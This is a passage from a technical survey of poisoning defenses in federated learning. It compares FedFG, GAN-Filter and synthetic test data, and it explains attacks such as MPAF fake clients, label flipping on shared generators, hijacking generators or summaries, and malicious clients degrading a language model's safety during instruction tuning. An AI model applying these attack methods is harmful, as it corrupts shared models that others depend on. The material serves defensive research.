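For a normal distribution, 1.4826 × MAD equals one standard deviation, so the rule rejects clients whose scores are more than three standard deviations above the median. Suppose five clients have outlier scores of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.61. The median is 0.22, the MAD is 0.02, and the cutoff is 0.31, so the server rejects only the last client. In a round without attackers, this rule can accept every client, which a cutoff at the mean or the median cannot do.

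The server averages the generators and classifiers of the clients that pass both tests, giving more weight to those with higher accuracy scores. It also uses the relative scores $\alpha_i$ of all clients, including those it has just rejected, as weights for the next round's preliminary generator.

### FedFG against GAN-Filter and the median

*FedFG* compares the defense with six others, among them the coordinate-wise median and GAN-Filter, whose generator learns only from the global model. Ten clients trained for 100 rounds, and one, two or three of them turned malicious at round 20. The attacks were sign flipping, inner product manipulation and MPAF.

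Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, designed this last attack for systems with millions of clients, where an attacker can hardly take over a large share of the real ones but can register fake ones. The attacker picks a base model $w'$ with low accuracy. In every round, each fake client sends a scaled-up step from the current global model toward it:

$$g_{\text{fake}}=\lambda\,(w'-w)$$

Suppose a parameter is 2 in the global model and 0 in the base model, and nine honest clients each send +0.1. With $\lambda=10$, one fake client sends −20. The average update is −1.91, so the parameter drops to 0.09, close to its value in the base model. The attacker needs no training data and no knowledge of the other clients. According to *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), the base model can be a randomly initialized network that does little better than guessing.

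The table shows final accuracy for some of *FedFG*'s tests. "Uneven" means that the data was divided among clients using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

| Data | Attack | Malicious | Plain averaging | Median | GAN-Filter | FedFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | MPAF | 10% | 9.6% | 94.2% | 9.6% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, even | Sign flipping | 30% | 8.3% | 81.7% | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| MNIST, uneven | MPAF | 10% | 10.2% | 10.5% | 10.2% | 92.4% |
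| MNIST, uneven | Sign flipping | 20% | 9.2% | 60.1% | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| MNIST, uneven | Inner product | 20% | 10.6% | 87.6% | 91.9% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, even | Inner product | 30% | 10.3% | 50.3% | 31.4% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10, even | MPAF | 30% | 10.6% | 48.7% | 10.6% | 55.7% |

FedFG was the only defense that never collapsed in these tests. But where GAN-Filter worked, it was about as good as FedFG, and on uneven MNIST with 20% malicious clients it was slightly better against two of the three attacks.

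In seven of the nine MPAF tests on evenly divided data, GAN-Filter's accuracy matched that of plain averaging to four decimal places. All seven figures are close to 10%, which is what a model gets on ten balanced classes if it gives every image the same label. *FedFG* attributes the failure to GAN-Filter's need for an unpoisoned global model to guide the generator, since an attack that pushes in the same direction for many rounds can corrupt that model. But the failure is still strange, because the attack began at round 20 and the global model was clean when the first malicious updates arrived. Any sensible test should have given a hugely scaled step toward a useless model a very bad score. *FedFG* doesn't specify which of GAN-Filter's three threshold rules it used, and the implementation may be partly responsible for the collapse. Until someone repeats the test, it is uncertain whether the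 result reflects a general weakness of GAN-Filter.

The median's results on uneven MNIST are also erratic. Under inner product manipulation, its accuracy was 10% with one malicious client, 88% with two and 84% with three. More attackers should not help a defense, so chance probably plays a large part in these figures. Differences of a point or two between defenses therefore mean little.

FedFG also has an advantage unrelated to its test, because each client keeps its own extractor, which no attacker can overwrite, while GAN-Filter and the median combine entire models. The comparison doesn't include a version of FedFG with private extractors but no filter, so it is unclear how much of the robustness comes from the synthetic features. On CIFAR-10, every defense stayed below 57% accuracy because the network was so small, and a stronger network might change the ranking.

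*FedFG* also tested attacks that began in the first round, before the generators had learned anything. On MNIST with 30% malicious clients, the cutoff stayed above every honest client's outlier score and below every malicious client's for all 100 rounds, under both sign flipping and inner product manipulation. When *FedFG* repeated the early attacks on unevenly divided data, several other defenses collapsed. GAN-Filter did especially badly, and its dependence on a clean global model is a convincing explanation here. The FedFG defense failed once, on uneven MNIST with 30% of the clients flipping signs. The tests of early attacks did not include MPAF.

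### Attackers help to write the test

FedFG's server averages the clients' generators before rejecting any clients, so malicious clients contribute to the features used to evaluate them. Nothing limits the size of their contribution, so a single client can control the preliminary generator, as it could with any plain average. A low weight from the previous round doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can scale up its parameters to compensate.

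FedFG still withstood MPAF, even though the attackers in its experiments tampered with both the generator and the classifier. This may be because its outlier score ignores the labels. Even if the synthetic features are meaningless, honest classifiers that started the round from the same global classifier may still make similar predictions, and a badly corrupted classifier will probably stand out.

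The outlier score fails when the attackers are as numerous as the honest clients and agree with one another. Suppose five honest clients are 0.1 apart, five malicious clients send identical classifiers, and the two groups are 0.6 apart. The honest clients have an outlier score of 0.38 and the malicious ones 0.33, so the attackers look slightly more normal. Only the accuracy score can separate the groups, and it depends on features that match their labels. On Fashion-MNIST, FedFG lost little or no accuracy under sign flipping and inner product manipulation with up to half the clients malicious, which is good evidence that the generator remained useful under those two attacks.

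However, neither score measures the generators. A malicious client could train an honest classifier and send it with a generator that produces 3s when the server requests 2s. The client might pass both tests, and the server would then merge its generator into the global one. After a few rounds, the attacker could start poisoning the classifier too. *FedFG* does not test any attack that targets the generator first.

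An attacker could also try to stop training. If one client in ten controls the preliminary generator, it can make features that its own classifier labels perfectly and that the nine honest classifiers almost always get wrong. If the honest classifiers' accuracy is below about 9%, their clients fall under the accuracy threshold. The attacker's classifier fails the outlier test because it disagrees with the other nine. The server would then have no updates left to average, and FedFG's algorithm doesn't specify what to do in that case.

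FedGuard is less exposed to this kind of takeover if its server draws the same number of images from each decoder. With ten decoders, for example, a malicious client can corrupt only the tenth of the test images that its own decoder generates.

Conditional generators are known to be vulnerable to wrong labels. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, studied clients that relabel every example of one class (the source) as another (the target) before training a shared GAN. If all classes are equally common, a share $m$ of the clients is malicious, and these clients count each relabeled example $r$ times, then the share of wrong images that the generator learns for the target class is

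$$\beta=\frac{mr}{1+mr}$$

If 10% of clients are malicious and count each relabeled example once, $\beta$ is 0.09. If they count each one five times, $\beta$ rises to 0.33, and a third of the 2s requested from the generator would be 3s.

Shah and Ghosh prove that, for small $\beta$, the generated target class approaches the source class in proportion to $\beta$, while its deviation from the true target class grows only with $\beta^2$. They conclude that the attack is effective and, because the deviation grows so slowly, hard to detect. Their measurements on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, don't really fit that slow growth. The KL divergence from the true target class jumped from 0.4 to 40 at $\beta=0.09$ and was still only 38 at $\beta=0.5$, whereas quadratic growth would have raised it about thirtyfold between those two values of $\beta$. Some of the jump may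 be the difference between any two training runs. In any case, the server could not use this measure to catch the attackers, because it would need real examples of the target class.

These experiments used plain averaging without a defense, so they show how much attackers can manipulate an unprotected generator. FedFG builds its preliminary generator the same way. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro list other attacks on shared generators, such as a backdoor in federated GANs for medical images and an attack that disrupts the generator's training with fake gradients.

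*FedFG* offers a convergence theorem, but the theorem assumes that verification works. In every round, the server must accept all the honest clients and reject all the malicious ones with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem then bounds the average squared gradient, which is near zero when training has settled. With the learning rate that *FedFG* recommends, the part of the bound due to failed verification is proportional to

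$$\delta\sqrt{R/Q}$$

where $R$ is the number of rounds and $Q$ the number of local training steps per round. If verification fails in a constant 1% of rounds, this term grows tenfold between round 100 and round 10,000. The bound therefore becomes useless in long training runs unless failures become rarer faster than $1/\sqrt{R}$. The theorem also assumes a limit on the damage from a failed round, but FedFG does not clip or rescale updates to enforce one.

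### What the generators reveal

A generator that imitates private data well may reveal some of that data. Bellafqira and colleagues raise this concern about FedGuard, whose decoders produce whole images on the server. The danger is greatest for a client with unusual records. If a hospital has only one scan of a rare tumor, a decoder that learns to draw the tumor may reproduce that scan.

*ALIGN-FL* (Gulati, Groß and Wunder, 2025) addresses this problem in a system where clients share only decoders and the server trains on the synthetic output. It uses differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, and also limits how sharply the decoder's output can change with its input. Both measures are meant to make the decoder replace sensitive outliers with typical examples. A defense that used them would gain privacy, but its test would cover unusual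 clients less well.

FedFG reveals less because its generator produces features, and the extractor that links them to images stays with the client. *FedFG* tested this with two gradient inversion attacks, which try to rebuild training images from the parameters a client shares. With plain averaging, the rebuilt images closely resembled the originals. Adding noise with a variance of 0.001 barely helped, and a variance of 0.1 still left faint outlines of digits and clothes. The attacks recovered little more than noise when FedFG was used.

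However, the server can also learn about a client's data without gradient inversion, by sampling as many features as it likes from the client's generator and checking, for example, whether a class is missing or whether the samples cluster around a few points. A server that also controls one client has a trained extractor and could look for images whose features match those samples. The inversion tests do not cover this possibility, and FedFG's generators have no formal privacy guarantee.

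## Generating test data with pretrained image and language models

When clients supply the generators, attackers among them can influence the test data. A server can avoid this by using a model that a third party has trained on web data. The server describes each class in words and the model generates the examples, so the server needs no seed data or help from clients. However, the model works only from these descriptions, so its examples may look quite different from the clients' data.

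### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Its training takes a real image $x_0$ and adds a little random noise $\varepsilon_t$ at each of many steps. The standard step, described by Morafah, Reisser and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Diffusion-based Data Augmentation for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, amounts to

$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\varepsilon_t$$

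where $\beta_t$ is a small number. With $\beta_t=0.02$, a pixel value of 0.8 shrinks to 0.79 and gains noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. After 300 such steps, about 5% of the original value is left and the image is almost pure noise.

A neural network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the step number, and has to predict the noise:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon_t-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

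To generate an image, the trained network starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise it predicts, and repeats this until a clean image remains.

The prompt steers each step. A text encoder turns it into vectors, which enter the network through layers called cross-attention. The network predicts the noise once with the prompt ($\varepsilon_p$) and once without it ($\varepsilon_\varnothing$), then exaggerates the difference by a guidance scale $s$:

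$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\varepsilon_p-\varepsilon_\varnothing)$$

If the two predictions for a value are 0.34 and 0.30, a scale of 7 gives 0.58. A high scale keeps images close to the prompt but makes them more alike. Stable Diffusion performs these steps on a compressed version of the image, then expands it with the decoder of a variational autoencoder.

### Text and table rows from a language model

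A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. To get labeled text, the server puts the label in the prompt. In *GPT-FL*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked the language model Gemini Pro for short remarks with a positive, negative or neutral sentiment, ten at a time. The "neutral" ones included "I'm feeling a bit under the weather" and "The food was just okay", which many people would call negative. The server therefore can't assume that the text matches the label it requested.

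For tabular data, the prompt can list the columns, their permitted values and the desired label. A program then reads the generated rows and discards impossible ones. A language model could produce plausible student records even if the server's seed records included no students, whereas a copula fitted to those seeds could not. However, the language model has no information about how many of a particular bank's customers are students.

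### A test set for ten classes

Suppose the clients train a classifier on CIFAR-10, whose classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The server usually has this list, because it designed a model with ten outputs. If it doesn't, it can collect the class names from the clients. GPT-FL can encode these names so that the server learns that 49 of 100 clients have pictures of dogs, but not which clients.

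The server then writes prompts. The simplest template is "a photo of a cat", but a thousand images from one prompt may show similar cats in similar poses. GPT-FL uses a language model to expand "airplane" into descriptions such as a large commercial airplane in a blue sky, and also draws the guidance scale at random between 1 and 5. Alharbi and colleagues combine randomly chosen attributes such as color, species, posture and surroundings. Five colors, four postures and five settings give 100 different prompts for a class.

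Each class gets the same number of generated images, for example 1,000. *XFED* (2026) shows why this balance matters by testing FLTrust with real root datasets skewed toward one class. On a dataset of shopping records, greater skew lowered the model's accuracy even without an attack and made attacks more damaging.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion normally produce images of 512 by 512 pixels, while CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32. The server should shrink the generated images and then process them the same way the clients process theirs. Otherwise the test images would be much sharper than the clients' training images.

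Next come the label checks. Tong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning*, use CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. Their method, FedDoG, compares each generated image with the text for every class and converts the similarities into probabilities $p(c)$. It keeps the image if the requested class has the highest probability and the normalized entropy is at most 0.3:

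$$H=-\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}p(c)\log p(c)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes. An image with a probability of 0.95 for cat and the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes has an entropy of 0.13 and passes. One with 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and the rest spread evenly has an entropy of 0.50, so the server discards it and generates another.

Checking the generated images with CLIP favors easy images. The check also isn't fully independent of the generator, because early versions of Stable Diffusion encoded prompts with CLIP's text encoder. If a wildlife dataset has a class called "crane", the generator may produce images of construction machines, and these may pass the check.

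Generation is slow but can happen before training starts. GPT-FL needed about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, so 10,000 images would take about 42 hours, plus time to replace discarded ones.

The server can now run every client's model on the images and apply one of the threshold rules, or train on the images to obtain a reference update for FLTrust. In the version of FLTrust that *Federated Art Chase* uses, the server applies its own reference update if every client's trust score is zero. If the root dataset is generated, synthetic images alone would then determine that round's update to the global model.

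### Defenses that use such data

The most direct evidence comes from ClipFL, a defense against bad labels rather than attackers, which Morafah, Chang and colleagues propose in *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (2024). In each of the first 80 rounds, ten of 100 clients train, and the server averages only the five models with the highest validation accuracy. The server also counts how often each client falls in the lower half. After round 80, it permanently removes a preset share of the clients, here the 50 with the highest counts, and the others train for 40 more rounds.

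Half the clients had randomly wrong labels on either 50% or 80% of their images. ClipFL normally used 5,000 real validation images. Morafah, Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 Stable Diffusion images instead, divided equally among the classes. The table shows the global model's accuracy on CIFAR-10. "Uneven" means a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

| Data | Wrong labels at noisy clients | Plain averaging | ClipFL, real images | ClipFL, synthetic images |
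|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 55.6% | 69.4% | 69.2% |
| Even | 80% | 42.2% | 59.1% | 58.8% |
| Uneven | 50% | 43.4% | 49.6% | 49.2% |
| Uneven | 80% | 34.6% | 48.3% | 47.9% |

Results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, were similar. Across both datasets, the synthetic images lowered accuracy by between 0.26 and 0.65 percentage points. These gaps are surprisingly regular, given that repeated runs of plain averaging on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 varied by about one percentage point in experiments by Morafah, Reisser and colleagues. Choosing different clients should add to this variation. Repeated runs of ClipFL would show whether the small drop in accuracy is reliable.

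Synthetic images may work well here because ClipFL only ranks the clients. If the images lower every model's accuracy by 20 points, the ranking stays the same. A client with half its labels wrong is also easy to recognize. But when fewer than 30% of noisy clients' labels were wrong, plain averaging did better than ClipFL, even when ClipFL used real validation images.

The server has to choose in advance what share of the clients to remove, so it needs a good estimate of how many are bad. With real images and evenly distributed data at the 50% noise level, 98% of the clients it removed were noisy. With unevenly distributed data this fell to 72%, so 14 of the 50 removed clients had correct labels. Morafah, Chang and colleagues do not report these shares for the synthetic images. ClipFL stops testing clients after 80 rounds, so an attacker could behave honestly until then and poison the last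 40.

SD-CSFL, a defense by Alharbi and colleagues, aims to detect attackers by running the clients' models on synthetic images and computing a score from the entropy of their predictions, which is low when a model is confident and high when it is unsure. The server rejects updates with irregular scores, using percentile thresholds that it adjusts during training. Entropy alone can't distinguish a confident correct answer from a confident wrong one, so label flipping is hard to detect with such a score.

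Alharbi and colleagues also prove a bound on false rejections using conformal prediction. The idea is that if the server rejects scores above the 95th percentile of honest scores, it rejects about 5% of honest updates, whatever the shape of the distribution. This requires a new honest client's score to behave like a random draw from the scores that set the threshold, which may not be true for a client with unusual data.

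Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, use synthetic images to protect the combined model without judging any client. GPT-4 writes prompts for the image generator DALL-E, which produces 10,000 images with equal numbers per class. Backdoor triggers often cause unusually large activations inside a network, so the server sets upper bounds $z_l$ on the activations in several layers and cuts off anything above them. It chooses the bounds by minimizing

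$$\sum_{x}\sum_{c}\big[\bar G_c(x)-G_c(x)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_l\|z_l\|$$

where $G_c(x)$ is the original model's raw score for class $c$ and $\bar G_c(x)$ is the score with the bounds in place. The first term preserves the model's behavior on the synthetic images, and the second pushes the bounds down. If accuracy on these images drops by less than 10%, the server raises $\lambda$ to tighten the bounds. If it drops by more, the server lowers $\lambda$. The first term compares the model with itself, so wrong labels on the synthetic images do little harm. Bi and Li designed the method partly for the case in which the generator itself supplies poisoned images.

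### Training and repairing models with generated data

Much of the other evidence on generated data in federated learning comes from systems that use the data for training. In GPT-FL, the server trains a model on synthetic examples before federated learning starts, and the clients then improve it with their real data. The table compares the model trained only on synthetic examples, plain averaging on the clients' data, and GPT-FL. The figures are accuracies for images and, for sound and text, F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms. The synthetic datasets were three times as large as the real ones.

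| Task | Synthetic only | Plain averaging | GPT-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.7 | 64.5 | 81.4 |
| Flowers, 102 types | 31.3 | 30.3 | 70.6 |
| Food, 101 dishes | 35.1 | 43.3 | 70.6 |
| Chest X-rays, 3 classes | 37.7 | 78.4 | 94.7 |
| Spoken commands | 26.2 | 73.7 | 81.9 |
| Environmental sounds | 12.7 | 22.8 | 41.8 |
| Sentiment of TV dialogue | 59.4 | 57.9 | 64.5 |

For everyday objects, training on the synthetic images produced a more accurate model than plain federated averaging on real data. For X-rays, it produced a model with accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common classes. GPT-FL still reached 95% accuracy on the X-rays because further training on the clients' real images made up for the poor start.

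Clients can also generate their own data. In Gen-FedSD, by Morafah, Reisser and colleagues, each client uses Stable Diffusion to fill the gaps in its dataset. A client with 250 cats, 100 dogs and no frogs adds 150 synthetic dogs and 250 synthetic frogs. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and a single fixed prompt template, the synthetic data raised accuracy from 59% to 71% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, and from 26% to 54% at 0.05. More varied prompts often raised accuracy further. The experiments include no attackers, but Gen-FedSD could help a defense by making honest clients' data more alike.

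Generated text can repair a language model after federated training. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 1,000 examples of helpful answers to ordinary requests and safe answers to harmful ones. The server then trained the finished global model on these examples. In one test, malicious clients had reduced the model's safety score to 26%, compared with 66% without an attack, and the repair raised it to 84%. When the damaged model wrote the examples, the score rose to 73%. The repair does not identify the malicious clients, so these results don't show whether generated text could expose them.

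### Why judging clients is different

Training on real data afterwards can correct errors learned from synthetic data, as it did for GPT-FL's X-rays. But when the server also uses the synthetic images to judge clients, a poor generator could make it reject the hospitals whose real X-rays the global model needs to correct those errors.

Test data needs fewer images than training data, and in some respects less variety, because the model doesn't have to learn the classes from it. If a model's true accuracy on generated images is 70%, measuring it on 100 images gives a standard error of 4.6 points, and 10,000 images reduce this to about 0.5. Beyond that, more images from the same prompts add little, because the remaining error comes from the difference between the generated images and the clients' own. This difference doesn't distort a ranking if it affects all honest clients equally, but it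 can if some clients have photographs and others have drawings.

GPT-FL's synthetic-only figures measure how well a model trained on generated images classifies real ones. A server that judges clients does the opposite, using generated images to test models trained on real ones. A very low figure, such as the one for X-rays, strongly suggests that the generated images lack the features that distinguish the classes, but a high figure doesn't guarantee that every honest client will pass the test.

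### Where prompts fail

ChatGPT's content policy prevented it from writing X-ray prompts for GPT-FL, so the image generator received only the class names. Better prompts might have helped somewhat, but viral pneumonia and COVID-19 differ on an X-ray in subtle patterns that a general image model has little chance to learn from captioned web pictures.

Specialized sensors pose a similar problem. A prompt can describe a cracked pipe, but not how the crack appears in one company's ultrasound scanner, with that scanner's noise and calibration. The sound generators in GPT-FL did poorly even on much more ordinary sounds. The speech model could not produce simple words such as "house", and generated recordings of water often sounded like music.

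Private text differs from public text in vocabulary and writing habits. A doctor's notes may consist mostly of abbreviations, and friends may use words in ways that nobody else does. A language model can imitate such writing if the server supplies examples, but then the server needs seed data again.

Some classes are defined only by local convention. Suppose a hospital network labels scans "urgent" according to its own staffing and treatment rules, and a generator's labels match those rules 80% of the time. A client whose model follows the rules perfectly would score only 80% on the synthetic data, and a malicious client could score higher by learning the generator's labels instead. The server can include the rules in the prompt if they are written down, but not if they exist only in the labels that the clients' staff assign.

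The versions of Stable Diffusion used in these experiments date from 2022. Newer generators would surely do better on flowers, food and speech, and may also do better on X-rays. But even a perfect generator can't infer an unwritten local rule from a class name.

### Conditioning on the clients' data

The server can collect summaries of clients' data and use them to guide the generator. In *Federated Generative Learning with Foundation Models (2023)*, clients upload text embeddings (prompts in numerical form), and the server generates training images from them.

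FedDoG uses the look of the images instead. Each client runs CLIP on its images and obtains a feature vector $r_{i,j}$ of length 1 for each. It then uploads the direction of their average, $r_i^*$, and the length of the average, $\rho_i$:

$$r_i^*=\frac{\sum_j r_{i,j}}{\big\|\sum_j r_{i,j}\big\|},\qquad \rho_i=\Big\|\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j r_{i,j}\Big\|$$

The length $\rho_i$ measures how similar the client's images are. Suppose a client has two images with features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.8, 0.4), so $\rho_i$ is 0.89 and the direction is (0.89, 0.45). Two images with opposite features would give a length of 0.

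The server feeds $r_i^*$ into Stable Diffusion through an add-on called IP-Adapter, which adds image guidance to the text guidance with a strength of

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\rho_i^{\gamma}}{\rho_i^{\gamma}+(1-\rho_i)^{\gamma}}$$

The strength equals $\rho_i$ when $\gamma=1$ and rises to 0.99 for this client when $\gamma=2$. The prompt still specifies the class, while the client's summary determines whether the image looks like a photograph, a painting or a sketch.

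Tong and colleagues tested this in a system where clients communicate only once and the server trains a classifier entirely on generated images. Each client held one style of image. In a variant called FedDoG-C, clients upload a separate summary for each class.

| Style of the real test images | Prompts only | FedDoG | FedDoG-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (PACS dataset) | 95.8% | 87.1% | 88.0% |
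| Sketches (PACS) | 31.1% | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| Photographs (DomainNet dataset) | 84.5% | 80.7% | 84.8% |
| Quick drawings (DomainNet) | 6.5% | 33.4% | 36.0% |

Given only class names, the generator mostly produced photographs, and the classifier was nearly useless on quick drawings. The summaries greatly improved accuracy on quick drawings, although 33% is still low. Accuracy on photographs fell in three of the four comparisons, probably because a smaller share of the training images now looked like photographs.

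For a defense, this would make the test fairer to honest clients with unusual images. But FedDoG does not evaluate clients, and Tong and colleagues assume that every summary is honest. A malicious client could upload any direction and set $\rho_i=1$ to maximize its effect. Because the components are public, the attacker could try many directions locally and choose one that produces images on which its poisoned model does well. The CLIP check would remove images that no longer resemble their class, but not images in a style that favors the attacker.

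The harm depends on how the server uses the summaries. If it tests each client only on images in that client's own style, an attacker can shape its own entire test. If it tests every client on an equal number of images generated from each summary, one malicious client among ten shapes a tenth of the images. This limits the attacker but brings back the original problem, since a client that has only sketches must again do well on images generated from the other nine clients' summaries.

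Summaries can also reveal private data. Tong and colleagues tested whether the server could tell if a particular image had contributed to a client's upload. They measured the probability that the attack ranked a contributing image above a non-contributing one, where 0.5 is random guessing. For FedDoG, it was between 0.50 and 0.53. For FedDoG-C, it was 0.76 when a client had two images per class and 0.54 when it had 32, because an average of fewer images reveals more about each. The test covers only whether an image was used. A summary also reveals the general look of a client's images, as it is meant to, and FedDoG-C's uploads show which classes the client has.

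## How realistic and class-balanced the generated data are

The server has to judge a generator's output no matter what the generator learned from, usually with few or no real examples for comparison. Five properties matter, and a generator can have some without the others. The table shows how each can fail for the class "cat".

| Property | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Visual realism | The cats have smeared fur or five legs |
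| Label correctness | Some of the "cats" are dogs |
| Variety within the class | Nearly every cat is an orange tabby facing the camera |
| Coverage of rare cases | No cat is hairless, wet or half hidden |
| Class proportions | The test set has ten cats and a thousand trucks |

Visual realism is the easiest to notice, but it matters least for accuracy scoring, which can work even with odd-looking images.

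### What the usual measures miss

The standard measure for image generators is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numerical features. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these features for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

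A lower FID means a closer match. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images. A generator that matches the standard deviation but has a mean of 1 gets an FID of 1. A generator that produces the same average image every time also gets an FID of 1, because its mean and standard deviation are both 0.

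FID also ignores labels. If a generator swapped the labels of all its cats and dogs, the FID of the whole dataset would stay the same. Computing FID for each class would reveal the swap, but the result is unreliable when a class has few images. FID can't score a single image either, so *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) scores each of its 275,472 synthetic images separately, using measures such as a classifier's confidence in the label and the distance to nearby real images. Those scores depend on 8,012 real images.

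In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) propose separate measures of realism (density) and variety (coverage). Both use a circle around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbor. Density is the average number of circles that a generated image falls into, divided by $k$. Coverage is the share of circles that contain at least one generated image. Suppose there are four real images, $k=1$, and ten generated images that all fall into the same circle and no other. The density is 1, as for a perfect generator, but the coverage is only 0.25.

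*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested density, coverage and ten similar measures on simple artificial distributions with known defects. Every measure failed many of the tests, and none was suitable for judging a generator's quality in absolute terms. All the measures still depended on dataset size with 1,000 real examples, and many did even with around 10,000, so a server with 100 real images can't learn much from them.

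Another approach is to train a classifier on generated images alone and measure its accuracy on real ones. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, did this for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 73% after training on real images, 43% with images from BigGAN-deep, a GAN, and 55% with images from VQ-VAE-2, an autoencoder. Yet BigGAN-deep had the better FID (11.8 against 38.1).

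The Classification Accuracy Score can also fail to reflect flaws in a generator. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator that copies its training images gets the same score as the real data, and that one that mixes good images with meaningless noise can also score well. Scattered wrong labels may do little harm, because a classifier only needs to give the right class a probability of 0.51 to count as correct. But in a test set, noise images and wrong labels directly lower the scores of good models.

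The reverse measure is the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones. Wrong labels and unrecognizable images lower it, but a generator that repeats one correctly classified image would still score 100%.

| Measure | Main use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Overall mismatch in features | Wrong labels, and whether realism or variety is at fault |
| Density | Unrealistic images | Repetition, wrong labels |
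| Coverage | Gaps in variety | Wrong labels, unrealistic extra images |
| Train on generated, test on real | Lack of useful variety, systematic label errors | Copied images, noise, scattered label errors |
| Train on real, test on generated | Wrong labels, unrecognizable images | Repetition, missing groups |

Class proportions need no special measure if the labels are right, because the server can simply count.

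### Generated images as training data

Generators have improved greatly since BigGAN. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reports a Classification Accuracy Score of 69% for Imagen, a text-to-image model, after fine-tuning on ImageNet. In *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset*, Resmini, Lomurno and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0 on each of ten datasets and generated up to 20 times as many images as were in the real dataset. Classifiers trained on these images were about as accurate as those trained on real ones, and in several cases more accurate. But a server without real data could not use this method, because it needs real images to write the prompts, tune the generator and train a classifier that labels the output.

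Without that help, newer generators can be worse than older ones. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compared 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 on 200 ImageNet classes. When the prompts contained only class names, classifiers trained on images from newer models tended to be less accurate on real photographs. The pattern was similar for object detection. Training on real images gave an average precision of 20.2 (higher is better), compared with 11.9 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), 6.5 for Flux-dev (2024) and 3.1 for Qwen-Image (2025).

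Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that the newer models follow prompts more closely but produce images that are too similar within each class and have poor fine texture. Detailed captions of real photographs restored some of the variety but barely improved the texture. Classifiers trained on real photographs recognized the generated images fairly easily. A test set of such images would have mostly correct labels but few hard cases, so a slightly damaged model might pass.

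Medical results also suggest that generated images work better as a supplement than as a replacement. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) reports that adding synthetic embryo images to a large real dataset improved classifiers, but replacing more than 60% of the real images significantly lowered accuracy in every configuration.

### Generated images as test data

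The training experiments matter most for direction scoring, where the server trains on the generated data. For accuracy scoring, accuracy on the test images only needs to rank the clients' models correctly, with damaged models at the bottom. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) gives an example in which synthetic data rank models correctly even though the real and synthetic distributions differ.

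Spearman's coefficient measures how well two rankings of $n$ models agree, where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s positions in the two rankings:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If two neighbors among five models swap places, it is 0.9.

*Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) found that models ranked similarly on real and synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) ran a larger test with newer generators in *GenSyn10*. They generated a counterpart to CIFAR-10 with FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, then used 10,000 of the images to test 17 classifiers trained for the real CIFAR-10. The match was mediocre by the usual measures, with an FID of 35 and only about a quarter of the generated images close to real ones. But the classifiers ranked in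 nearly the same order on both datasets, with a Spearman coefficient of about 0.95 based on their published accuracies. The table shows five of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.1% | 85.0% |
| InceptionV3 | 93.7% | 86.4% |
| MNASNet-1.0 | 81.7% | 74.3% |

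Large differences between models on real images also appeared on generated ones, but small differences were unreliable. MobileNetV2 was slightly ahead of InceptionV3 on real images and 1.4 points behind on generated ones. ViT-Base/16's lead over MobileNetV2 grew from less than a point on real images to almost eight on generated ones.

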